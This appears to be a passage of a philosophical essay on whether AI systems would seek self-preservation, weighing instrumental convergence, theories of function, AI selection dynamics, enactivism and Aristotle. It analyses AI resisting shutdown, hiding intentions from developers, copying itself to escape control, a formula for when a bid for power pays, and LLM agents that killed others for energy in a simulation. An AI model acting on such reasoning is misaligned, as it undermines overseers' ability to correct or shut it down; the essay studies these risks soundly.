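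People are the best example we have of intelligent agents, so their restraint is evidence against the catastrophe claim, but it is weaker evidence about self-preservation. Someone fetching coffee from the kitchen rarely faces a threat, but if the café is across a busy road, they look before crossing. Instinct may explain some of that caution, but it can't explain why people renew their work permits or back up their files, since our ancestors had neither. People do these things because they can see that their plans depend on them.

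If natural selection gave us a taste for dominance, it presumably also gave us some of the sympathy and concern for reputation that stop us from going to extremes to get what we want. A machine without an evolutionary past would lack both the taste for dominance and the restraint unless it acquired them in some other way, such as learning from human writing.

### What hearts are for

Zador and LeCun's argument conflates where a tendency came from with whether a system has it now. Theories of biological function differ on how much origin matters. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is *Z* if the thing is there because it does *Z*, and *Z* happens as a result of its being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise.

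Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the selected-effects account by tying the word "because" to past natural selection. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three advantages of the account. It explains why a trait exists. It separates functions from lucky accidents, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It also makes sense of malfunction. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping because the definition, as Millikan puts it, "looks to history" and not just to what the thing can do now.

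Robert Cummins thought this was the wrong thing to explain. On his causal-role account of 1975, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. The heart pumps blood, which contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen to its tissues. The same analysis works for the pistons in a car engine, and it doesn't depend on a part's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a drawback that Cummins was willing to accept. If a heart has a hole in it and can't circulate enough blood, we can't say that it is failing to perform its function, because on this account it doesn't have that function.

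Christopher Boorse also looked at what a part does now, but he required it to serve a goal. *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains that goal-contribution accounts like his start with a goal-directed system and define a trait's function as its contribution to the system's goal. On this view, pumping is the heart's function because it helps the animal survive and reproduce. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Nagel similarly thought that when we say a part has a function, we always have some goal of the larger system in mind.

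Suppose the coffee robot locks the kitchen door for the first time. On Cummins's account, the routine that locks the door already has a function, because it contributes to the robot's capacity to deliver coffee. On Boorse's account, the routine has a function if the robot is goal-directed. On the selected-effects account, it has no function unless the designers' choices or the robot's training count as a kind of selection. The robot is equally likely to deliver the coffee whichever account is correct.

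Wright's example of plankton shows why the lack of a function need not mean the lack of a goal. The plankton aim for constant light and probably avoid predators as a result. Wright pointed out that we can find out what their movement aims at by experimenting with artificial lights. If we also put predators that hunt by smell at the depth where the light is right, the plankton would presumably swim there anyway. Survival is therefore the function of their movement but not its goal.

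The coffee robot, by contrast, tries to stay switched on so that it can deliver coffee, even though no history of selection has given its behaviour that function. So Zador and LeCun may be right that machines have no evolved instinct for survival, but it doesn't follow that machines won't try to survive.

Okasha limits how far goals and functions can differ in evolved creatures. The plankton's goal can be constant light while the function is safety, because the two merely tend to go together. If keeping the light constant actually made the plankton safer, then doing so would itself have helped them survive, and we could just as well call that the function. This limit doesn't apply to the robot, because its goal of staying on comes from a calculation.

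### A robot made by lightning

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical replica of him, which went home and carried on with his life. Philosophers call the replica Swampman. Suppose lightning instead strikes a scrapyard and, by chance, produces an exact duplicate of the coffee robot, with the same program and a charged battery.

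The duplicate's parts work, but like a heart formed by chance, they have no selected functions. This is because whether a trait has a function depends entirely on its history, as Garson writes in a later paper.

The usefulness claim doesn't change, because in the same kitchen with the same people, locking the door helps the duplicate as much as it helps the original. The duplicate's program also makes the same comparison, so it locks the door. If "pursuit" means choosing actions for their expected effects, then the pursuit claim doesn't change either.

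A selected-effects theorist might object that the duplicate has no expectations. According to teleosemantics, a state of a brain or machine represents something only if it has the right kind of function. If having a function requires a history, the duplicate's map of the kitchen isn't a map of anything, and on the intentional view of goals the duplicate doesn't have the goal of delivering coffee. Davidson also denied that Swampman has thoughts, although his reason was that it had never learned its words from the things they stand for.

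Someone who accepts this has to reword the pursuit claim to cover systems that merely work as agents do. The rewording doesn't change what the duplicate will do, and an engineer who had read its program could still predict that it would lock the door. Nor does it matter for the machines people worry about, which have a history of some kind because they come from designers and training.

A physicalist can deny that the duplicate has goals. Garson presents the selected-effects account as part of an attempt to fit purpose and representation into the natural world, so its supporters are often physicalists. The example requires only that physical duplicates behave alike in the same circumstances, or at least have the same chances of each behavior. A dualist who thinks that planning requires a soul can reject this assumption, but would presumably also doubt that the original robot could plan.

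### Whether training is a kind of selection

If the lightning-made robot began to learn from experience, Garson would say that it had started to acquire functions. On his generalised account, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused it to be reproduced or retained in preference to others in a population. A rat in a cage may run, jump or pull a lever. If only the lever brings food, the rat comes to pull it more often. Pulling the lever then acquires the function of producing food, without any animal having to die or have offspring.

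Garson's main example is competition between connections in the brain. In the 1960s, experimenters covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the following months, most neurons in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and didn't recover when the other eye was uncovered. Kittens with both eyes covered kept the normal pattern, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The active connections had displaced the inactive ones. Garson concludes that the surviving connections acquired the function of carrying information from the open eye.

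Critics replied that the theory implies that rocks have functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting erosion. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach don't affect one another's chances of lasting, but his critics then imagined rocks smashing together as they rolled down a mountain. He now requires that the members of a population affect one another's prospects by using the same resources, which connections in the brain can do but the rocks don't.

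The theory is meant for living things, so applying it to machines takes some interpretation. A computer usually trains a neural network by measuring its errors and slightly adjusting all its connections to reduce them. There is only one network, and it's not obvious that anything in it is competing. Garson thinks that Hebb's rule creates no functions on its own. Under that rule, neurons that are active together become more strongly connected, but one connection doesn't compete with another. Ordinary training may be more like Hebb's rule in this respect.

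Reinforcement learning is closer to the rat. The system tries various actions, and those that bring reward become more probable. Since the probabilities must add up to one, other actions become less probable. We could say that the actions compete for chances to occur.

Suppose the coffee robot doesn't plan at all, and locks the door in a fraction *x* of its training runs. As before, it succeeds 94.05 per cent of the time with the door locked and 85.5 per cent with it open. Under a simple rule that repeats actions in proportion to their success, the fraction in the next round is

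$$x' = \frac{0.9405\,x}{0.9405\,x + 0.855\,(1-x)}.$$

Biologists use an equation of the same form to describe how a more fertile type spreads through a population. Each round multiplies the odds of locking the door by 1.1. If the robot starts by locking it one time in a hundred, it does so more than half the time after 49 rounds.

On Garson's account, locking the door would then have the function of preventing shutdown, but only if the robot sometimes left the door open in training and the runs with the door locked went better because nobody could switch it off. If they went better because the door kept out noise that interfered with the robot's microphone, the function would be to keep out noise, and protection against shutdown would be a lucky accident, just as it is a lucky accident that noses can hold up glasses. If nobody ever tried to switch the robot off in training, avoiding shutdown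 could not have become a function of anything it learned there.

A planning robot doesn't need such training. Even if it had never met anyone who wanted to switch it off, it might work out what to do when it heard that somebody was coming to do so. To an observer, a planned response and a trained habit could look the same until circumstances changed.

| Change in circumstances | Robot that plans | Robot with a trained habit |
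|---|---|---|
| A timer, which it never met in training, will cut its power at noon | Tries to stop the timer, if it understands what the timer does | Locks the door as usual |
| A second robot will bring the coffee if this one stops | Has no reason to lock the door | Locks the door as usual |
| The coffee has arrived | Has no reason to lock the door | May still lock it |

The second row resembles Dickinson's test of whether a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The third shows that LeCun's point about the robot losing interest in self-preservation holds for systems that plan but not necessarily for those that act from habit. So training could give a machine something like the instinct that he and Zador said it would lack. A real system might well combine the two, for example if training rewarded it for making long plans and the best plans included staying switched on.

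### Competition between machines

Even if no single machine's training selects for self-preservation, competition between machines might. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection doesn't require genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three. They differ in design, developers base new ones on old ones, and the more useful ones are copied and imitated more.

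Hendrycks expects the result to be selfish systems, meaning ones that tend to spread their own information at the expense of others', whether or not they intend to. For example, a company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Systems that resist deactivation, or make themselves hard to do without, will also tend to remain in use.

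Hendrycks contrasts this "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence, and the two can lead to different behaviour. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps to spread the information it shares with its relatives. Similarly, selection could favour a system that gave up its own existence to save similar systems, or that shared its power with offspring. A planner might instead try to survive even if this reduced the number of systems like it, as long as surviving served its goal. Hendrycks also doubts that a paperclip maximiser would do well among competitors that didn't put effort into making paperclips.

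Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people have killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and they think this describes AI systems, since people decide which ones to develop and release. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for the blind selection found in the wild.

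The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites because it makes no reference to biology, helps to show what they disagree about. Let *z* measure how strongly a system resists shutdown, and *w* the number of successors it has. If successors exactly resemble their predecessors, the average level of resistance changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The equation applies equally to wild wolves and to spaniels bred by people. Resistance spreads if the systems that resist most have more successors than the others, and declines if they have fewer. We can't predict which will happen from Lewontin's conditions alone, so Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks needs a further argument about what developers and customers reward.

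He argues that competing developers can't select whatever they like, because one that insists on harmless systems may lose its market to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures revealed after the Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft and is harder to understand, but point out that breeders managed for centuries without knowing anything about genes.

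A breeder doesn't have to understand genes to notice that a dog bites. A developer may have more trouble noticing that a system resists shutdown, especially if it does so only when nobody is watching. Suppose systems that resist would leave 20 per cent more successors than those that don't, because they get more done, but developers detect a fraction *d* of them and allow these no successors. Resistance then spreads if

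$$1.2\,(1-d) > 1,$$

that is, if developers catch fewer than one in six. The figures are invented, but Hendrycks's prediction and Boudry and Friederich's can both come true under the same rules, depending on how much resistance pays and how often developers catch it. Even reliable control wouldn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could deliberately breed AI systems to be lethal, as some people breed dogs to fight, and these would still count as domesticated.

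Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that a system understands what developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what the argument was meant to show. The reply works if selection is the only possible source of self-preservation. But a planner can't achieve a long-term goal if developers discard the planner, so it could have a reason to hide its intentions even if no earlier selection had made it selfish. Boudry and Friederich mention instrumental convergence as a separate argument and set it aside, so they leave this possibility open.

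They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. If the copies varied, blind selection could favour the ones best at staying alive and resisting control, though it might not if the systems were intelligent enough to direct their own development. An accident or a reckless developer could start a feral population, but so could a planning system that copied itself to other computers to avoid being shut down. That system would be copying itself to serve its goal, but selection could then favour copies that were good at surviving, whether or not they still served that goal.

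## The living cell and the view that only self-maintaining things have goals

Some biologists and philosophers think that only things that maintain themselves can have goals. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself for as long as it lives, because it begins to fall apart if its chemistry stops. A program that has copied itself to another computer doesn't have to do this, because the disk preserves the file whether or not the program runs. On this view, competition between copies could produce programs that spread widely, but not programs that want to survive.

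This view doesn't require a soul or a vital force. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, points out that organisms consist of common chemical elements and obey the laws of physics. Their distinguishing feature is how their processes depend on one another. A physicalist can therefore accept that bacteria have goals and deny that computers do.

### How a cell makes itself

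The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", meaning self-making, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps regenerating the processes that make it up (self-production) and sets itself apart from its surroundings (self-distinction). A crystal growing in a solution also forms by itself and can last a long time, but it isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't keep regenerating the processes that formed it.

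In Jaeger's description of a free-living cell, three kinds of process support one another. Metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold or assemble into working parts, including the membrane, but only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. Proteins in the membrane maintain that composition by controlling what enters and leaves, and they let in the nutrients that metabolism needs. If any of the three processes stops, the others soon fail.

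Quanta Magazine credits the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo with noticing in 2005 that self-production and self-distinction conflict. The cell has to take in matter and energy from outside to produce itself, but it also has to close itself off to remain distinct. If the membrane let everything through, the cell's contents would drift away, and if it let nothing through, the cell would starve. The cell survives by adjusting what the membrane lets through to suit its needs and surroundings.

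In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) used "adaptivity" to mean a system's capacity to regulate itself to avoid conditions that would destroy it. Autopoiesis alone is all or nothing, but adaptivity allows for degrees. A cell that is short of sugar is still alive but doing badly, and it can respond before it dies. Di Paolo takes the enactive approach, which traces perception, thought and language back to this kind of self-maintenance. On this view, sugar is good for a bacterium because its metabolism needs it, and nobody has to assign it that value.

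### What closure and precariousness require

Enactive thinkers hold that a living system is closed and precarious. Closure is a condition on how processes depend on one another. Write *q* → *p* if process *p* depends on process *q*. A set *S* of processes is closed if, for every process *p* in it,

$$q \to p \quad\text{and}\quad p \to r \qquad \text{for some } q, r \in S \text{ other than } p.$$

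In other words, each process in the set depends on another process in the set and supports another. On a literal reading of this definition, two unrelated bacteria would together form a closed set, so the processes presumably also have to form one connected network. A closed set can still depend on things outside it. A cell, for example, needs sugar, warmth and much else that it doesn't produce.

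A closed system is precarious if its processes would run down without one another's support. Enzymes wear out, for example, and if the rest of the cell stopped working, nothing would replace them.

The organisational account uses closure to define what parts are for. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009), a part has a function if it helps maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part, as the heart does by pumping blood. Like the selected-effects account, this explains why hearts exist by what they do, but it refers to the present body instead of its ancestors. A heart that formed by chance would therefore have a function once it and a body were keeping each other alive. The account also gives a standard for success, since a heart that doesn't pump undermines the conditions of its own existence. Reproductive organs are a harder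 case, because they do little to maintain the animal that has them. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) extends the account to cover them.

This is a theory of the functions of parts, and it doesn't imply that machines have no goals. Mossio and colleagues expect it to apply to artefacts too, though they leave the details for later work. A conclusion about machines' goals requires the further enactive claim that only a closed and precarious system can have goals of its own.

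Language models don't meet these conditions. A model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which training has fixed. To answer a question, a computer uses the weights to choose a word, adds the word to the text and repeats the process. The words affect the rest of the answer but leave the weights as they were, so the output does nothing to maintain the model. The weights aren't precarious either, because they can sit unused on a disk for years and then work as well as before. (Some bacteria can do something similar by forming spores, but an active bacterium can't.)

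Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Transforming Agency*. They argue that a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks", is not the product of its own activity, does not generate its own goals, and is only partly the source of its interactions with the world.

A model's output can affect its survival. If a chatbot talks nonsense, customers may leave and the company may withdraw it. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing time would arguably be closer to a living thing, because it would stop running if it stopped working. But in both cases people or other machines would still make and store the model, so the agent's work would pay for its computing time without producing the parts that do that work.

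### Why biologists object to comparing organisms with machines

Nahas traces much of the confusion about purpose to "artifact models", which treat organisms as if they were designed machines. His examples include the feedback theory of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, and Mayr's idea of a genetic program. He argues that these models explain things in the wrong order. To say what a machine part is for, we have to mention an activity that serves some agent's goal, so we can't use machines to explain what it is to be an agent.

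This is a good objection to anyone who says that a torpedo has a goal because its designers intended it to hit ships. It is weaker against someone who describes only how the torpedo corrects its course. Nahas would say that this description leaves out whose goal it is. That may be true, but a sailor doesn't need to know whose goal it is to predict where the torpedo is going.

Nahas also disagrees with those who think an organism's main goal is to stay alive. He defines agents as systems that pursue a way of life through many activities that fit together over a life cycle. A Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies has completed its way of life. So one can hold that real goals require a living agent without holding that the agent's main goal is survival.

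Jaeger puts survival first and recognises self-sacrifice as an exception, which he mostly explains by the benefit to offspring and relatives. His case against machine agency starts from the separation of hardware and software. Engineers design computers so that the same machine can run almost any program. A cell has no such separation, because its DNA encodes the enzymes that copy and read that DNA. A cell also has to use energy to keep existing, whereas people can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting how it performs. Jaeger concludes that nothing matters to an algorithm and that its goals always come from outside. Programmers could simulate autopoiesis, as they have in simple computer models since the 1960s, but he thinks a simulation would leave out some of what an organism can do.

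However, Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, choose between tasks without direct human intervention, and contain models of the physical world. The coffee robot needs only these features to resist being switched off. Its goal came from its owner, but it may still lock the kitchen door to keep the owner from the switch, because the locked door is equally useful wherever the goal came from.

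Jaeger nevertheless judges it extremely unlikely that an autonomous general intelligence will escape human control. This conclusion relies on a further claim about ability, that organisms live in a "large world", where problems are vague and information is scarce or misleading, while algorithms live in a "small world", where every problem is well defined. If algorithms could not cope with ambiguity, nobody could build a capable planner for the real world, which would undermine the existence claim.

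This claim about ability has held up badly. Barandiaran and Almendros agree with Jaeger that language models are not autonomous agents, but they note that the models hold open-ended conversations and explain jokes, which critics had long thought computers could not do. The biological differences between cells and computers may all be real without limiting what computers can do.

### Hinton's argument and the enactive reply

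The disagreement came into the open in 2026, in the Quanta Magazine essay that quoted both Geoffrey Hinton and Di Paolo. Hinton's argument about survival can be set out as follows:

1. An agent has a goal that people gave it, and it can form subgoals that serve this goal.
2. It is intelligent enough to realise that it has to survive to achieve the goal.
3. An agent that realises this will make survival a subgoal.
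4. Therefore, the agent will try to survive.

Di Paolo said that an AI system would care about its survival only if it had a body whose parts depended on one another and on the outside world, with nothing guaranteed. The enactive argument then runs:

1. Things can be good or bad for a system only if it has to keep producing itself and could fail to do so.
2. A system can care about something only if things can be good or bad for it.
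3. Today's language models, and the agents that companies build from them, do not have to produce themselves.
4. Therefore, they do not care about anything, including their own survival.

Di Paolo added that a machine that did care would not put our goals ahead of its own existence. The essay infers that self-preservation has to be the core goal rather than a subgoal, so Hinton's argument fails on the enactive view.

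The inference is too strong even for living things. On the enactive view, they could have no goals if they were not alive, but it doesn't follow that survival never serves their other goals. Someone with a serious illness may go through an exhausting treatment mainly because they want to see their children grow up, though they also value their life for its own sake.

More importantly, the two arguments have different conclusions. Hinton's is about what an agent will try to do, and the enactive one is about whether it cares. They conflict only if the enactive view also holds that a system must care about surviving in order to protect itself.

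| Claim | If a machine that doesn't maintain itself won't act protectively | If it may act protectively but won't care |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Holds, unless planning also requires self-maintenance | Holds, though it needs rewording if only things that care have goals |
| Usefulness | Holds | Holds |
| Pursuit | Fails for ordinary computers | Holds, with the same rewording |
| Catastrophe | Fails for ordinary computers | Still needs its own argument, as before |

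The coffee robot is a counterexample to the extra premise. It can decide whether to lock the door just by comparing its chances of success either way, and those chances stay the same if we say that it doesn't really care about coffee.

Di Paolo's remarks in the essay are mostly about caring, and he may well be right about that. Whether a machine cares could matter for how we should treat it, and perhaps for whether it is conscious. But the essay also concludes that we need not fear AI systems developing a will to live and then tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown, unless we tell them to. That conclusion is about behaviour, and Hinton's argument requires only that we give them some other task that they need to keep running to complete.

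Melanie Mitchell, whom the essay also quotes, thinks that people project an instinct for self-preservation onto AI systems because the systems use language so well. But she also says that letting these systems loose with access to your bank account could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing".

### Simulated agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested how language models behave when they need energy to persist. They used eight models to control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay still, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. It could give energy to other agents, kill them to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. If its energy ran out, the program removed it. The instructions included these rules but did not include survival as a goal or,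 in most experiments, any other goal.

When energy was plentiful and attacks were disabled, agents controlled by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami then ran two harsher tests. In the first, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. In some runs, the instructions included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." In the second, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the north, either by a safe path or across a poison zone described to them as deadly.

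| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked, with the "game" sentence | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, poison path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
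| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Some agents explained their actions. One that had decided to attack sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." But Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of runs, even though this shortened its time in the simulation.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, probably picked up from human writing. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent when a sentence about a game was added to its instructions, which they take as a sign that its attacks were not just strategic play. The opposite conclusion seems at least as reasonable. If one sentence is enough to suppress the attacks, the model may have been acting out whatever story the instructions suggested, and the original instructions mentioned dying and killing. The sample also appears small, since every percentage is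 a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six runs per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five runs without the sentence and one with it, and a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The results also do not support the paper's claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

The first test also has little to do with Hinton's argument, because the agents had no final goal for survival to serve. The second test gave them one, but its results are hard to interpret. If the poison would kill an agent before it reached the treasure, turning back did not sacrifice the task, which was already impossible. If the agent could have reached the treasure before dying, a planner whose only goal was the treasure should have gone ahead. The models that always obeyed got on average less than half as far north on the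 poison path as most models did on the safe one, which suggests that the poison usually stopped them.

The simulation bears on the enactive view because none of its agents produced or maintained itself. An agent's energy was a number in a message, and when the number fell too low, the program deleted the agent but left the language model intact. Some agents still killed others for energy. The killing was simulated and may have been imitation, but it shows that protective behaviour doesn't require closure or precariousness. Researchers have also tested language models in more realistic situations where somebody is about to shut them down, and those tests are better evidence of what such systems do when they have a task to finish.

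### A robot that could overheat

Di Paolo can imagine a robot that would meet the enactive conditions. Its skills weaken when it stops using them, but using them can make it overheat, so it has to manage its temperature and energy while keeping up the skills it needs to restore itself. If given a job, this robot might ask to do it tomorrow instead. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably refuse to go to Mars and tell them to go instead.

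In some ways, this robot would have a stronger reason to preserve itself than the coffee robot. The coffee robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once the coffee has arrived, but the overheating robot always needs to keep itself going, and a successor that did the same work would not meet that need. It also could not easily back itself up if its skills exist only as long as it uses them.

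Whether this would lead it to seek power depends on its circumstances. Suppose the robot has a constant chance *h* of being destroyed each day, so that it can expect to last 1/*h* days. A bid for power would destroy it immediately with probability *q*, and would otherwise reduce the daily risk to *h′*. If the robot wants to last as long as possible on average, it should make the attempt when

$$\frac{1-q}{h'} > \frac{1}{h}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q < 1 - \frac{h'}{h}.$$

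If the machine's owners look after it well, and power would reduce its daily risk of destruction by only a tenth, it should try to gain power only if the chance of being destroyed immediately in the attempt is below 10 per cent. If they are likely to scrap it soon, and power would reduce the daily risk from one in ten to one in a hundred, it should accept any chance of immediate destruction below 90 per cent. Threatening such a machine could therefore be dangerous.

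The formula treats the robot as a maximiser, but living things often don't maximise. A cell keeps its internal chemistry within certain limits, and too much of a useful substance can kill it. The overheating robot would likewise have little use for more power than its body could handle. It would also be limited in how much it could learn. If it could work six hours a day without overheating and each skill took half an hour of daily practice, it could keep up at most twelve skills. An ordinary program has no such limit, because its skills don't fade when nobody uses them.

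These limits apply to the robot's body, not to everything it might control. People also overheat, forget what they don't practise and can digest only so much food, but some have built fortunes and armies far beyond their bodily needs. Masumori and Ikegami hope that AI systems with a stake in their own survival would learn to cooperate, because those that shared society's values would get more resources and support. This seems plausible while the machines depend on people for energy and repairs, but it is less reassuring about machines that can get these things for themselves.

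Companies have little reason to build the overheating robot, because customers want systems that work all day and don't object to dangerous jobs. Companies have much more reason to build capable planners that pursue other people's goals, and Hinton's argument applies to these planners whether or not they care about anything.

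## Aristotle's artefacts and purposes given from outside

Aristotle distinguished things that have purposes of their own from things that get their purposes from people. His distinction is a good test of whether the convergence argument needs physicalism, because it belongs to a metaphysics that most physicalists reject. According to this metaphysics, called hylomorphism, an oak's matter could have been something else, and its form makes that matter an oak. Physicalists think that the tree's particles and their arrangement settle everything about it, whereas Thomists, who follow the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas's interpretation of Aristotle, think that the tree has a "substantial form", which explains what its parts do and doesn't reduce to them.

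### The bed and the oak

Aristotle thought that natural things contain the source of their own characteristic changes. An oak takes in nourishment, grows and produces acorns without anyone making it do so. A wooden bed changes too, but it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and if it falls apart, it becomes a bed again only when somebody repairs it. The oak's ends are intrinsic because they belong to what it is to be an oak, while the bed's end, to be slept on, is extrinsic because makers and users give it that end. A thing can have either kind of end without consciously aiming at it.

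Feser (2023), a Thomist philosopher, uses the example of a hammock that Tarzan makes from liana vines. The vines tend by themselves to take root and grow towards the canopy, but not to hold up a sleeper. Everything the hammock can do comes from the powers of the vines and Tarzan's intention to use them as a hammock. In the Thomistic Institute's technical terms, the vines have a substantial form, while the hammock has only an "accidental" form that Tarzan imposed on the vines.

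Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, classes AI systems as artefacts, like Aristotle's bed. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but it has no natural tendency to serve customers. Designers, training and deployment give the system that end. Unlike a simple bed, an AI system has many layers, and what counts as matter depends on the layer. Just as flesh and bone are the matter of a hand, chips are the matter of a computing system, which is the matter of a trained model, which is the matter of a service that a company sells. People can impose a different end at each layer, so training may reward one thing while the company wants another and the user a third. Fourie thinks some unwanted behaviour comes from the way these ends interact.

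### If there is to be a house

If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams, suitably arranged, though nothing in the nature of clay requires anyone to build one. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, as opposed to the absolute necessity of what could not be otherwise. It applies to imposed ends as well as natural ones. If a carpenter sets out to make a bed, it has to be stable and roughly level, even though being slept on is not a purpose that belongs to wood by nature.

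Fourie uses this idea to explain instrumental goals. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People impose an end on an AI system through training and use.
2. The system works towards that end over a long period, in a place where resources are limited.
3. Under these conditions, the end may be out of reach unless the system acquires resources.
4. Acquiring resources is then hypothetically necessary, and the system may learn to do it even if no designer asked for it.

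If these steps work, they take an Aristotelian to something close to the usefulness claim and part of the way to the pursuit claim. None of them attributes a soul, a mind or a purpose of its own to the machine.

The third step is stronger than anything Bostrom said, because being necessary for an end is more than being helpful. If *E* is the end and *C* is some condition, *C* is necessary for *E* when

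$$P(E \mid \text{not } C) = 0.$$

The coffee robot succeeded 85.5 per cent of the time with the kitchen door open, so locking the door was helpful but not necessary. Even bricks are necessary only for a brick house, since people also build with wood and stone.

Extra resources are sometimes strictly necessary, but a long horizon doesn't always make them so. Suppose the pi machine has to compute *n* digits in *T* days, and each processor computes *r* digits a day. As a simplification, it then needs at least

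$$\frac{n}{rT}$$

processors. If each one manages a billion digits a day, two trillion digits in 100 days takes 20 processors, but two trillion in 200 days takes only 10. A machine that already has 10 must find more to meet the early deadline and can meet the later one with what it has. For a fixed target, more time makes extra resources less necessary.

Fourie's claim fits ends that keep using things up. If an office drinks 20 cups of coffee a day and has 500 pods, the pods last 25 days. A robot that has to supply the office for a week needs no more pods, but if it has to supply the office for a year, somebody has to buy more. The robot need not buy them itself, because the end requires only that there be pods, and the owner could order them.

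Everything that helps achieve an end is also necessary to it when the end is to produce as much of something as possible. If the pi machine's end is to compute as many digits as it can, it fails to achieve that end whenever it passes up a processor that would have added to the total. Hypothetical necessity therefore leads to unlimited acquisition most directly for maximisers, and Bostrom's argument about resources also works best for them.

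### Who fetches the bricks

A half-built house needs more bricks to be finished, but it can't act to get them, and if nobody brings any, it stays half-built. Hypothetical necessity means that the end fails unless the condition is met. It doesn't determine whether the condition will be met. Fourie recognises this limit, describing hypothetical necessity as an explanatory relation and "not (yet) a claim about deliberation or practical reason". Drawing a conclusion about behaviour from it requires a further premise.

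A house gets its purpose from its builder, while an oak, according to Aristotle, gets its purpose from its own nature, which makes it grow the parts it needs to feed itself. A machine's purpose can come from its designers, as when they program a robot vacuum cleaner to return to its dock. It can also come from training, as it did for the robot that came to lock the door out of habit.

A planning system itself does the builder's job of working out the means to an end. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes deliberation as reasoning back from an end to something one can do now. A program that starts from coffee on the table and works back to a charged battery does something similar, whether or not it counts as deliberation. So Fourie's argument needs the same extra premise as Bostrom's, that the system selects actions for their effects on the end. Aristotle's account of artefacts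 neither supplies this premise nor rules it out. Fourie adds that "pursuing" objectives should be read as a description of how such systems function. On that reading, he can accept the pursuit claim for systems that plan.

### Accidents and what people can manage

Fourie also describes a route to similar behaviour that doesn't depend on necessity. In one of Aristotle's examples, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money and repays him. Each had a reason to be there, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, a system's training data, a user's request and a quirk of the company's computers could combine to produce behaviour nobody aimed at.

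Suppose a robot has learned to shut doors to keep buildings warm, and a company puts it in an office where the off switch is behind one of the doors. When it shuts that door, the robot will seem to be protecting itself. This could be a nuisance or even a danger, but it doesn't support instrumental convergence, because such accidents don't generally favour survival. A robot that had learned to open doors to let in fresh air would make the switch easier to reach.

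Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them as if they were bugs. He gives this advice for accidental goals because nobody can foresee every way a complex system will interact with its surroundings. This seems right, though it applies to every kind of accident. He gives the same advice for goals that come from hypothetical necessity because they follow from the end, the horizon and the environment taken together.

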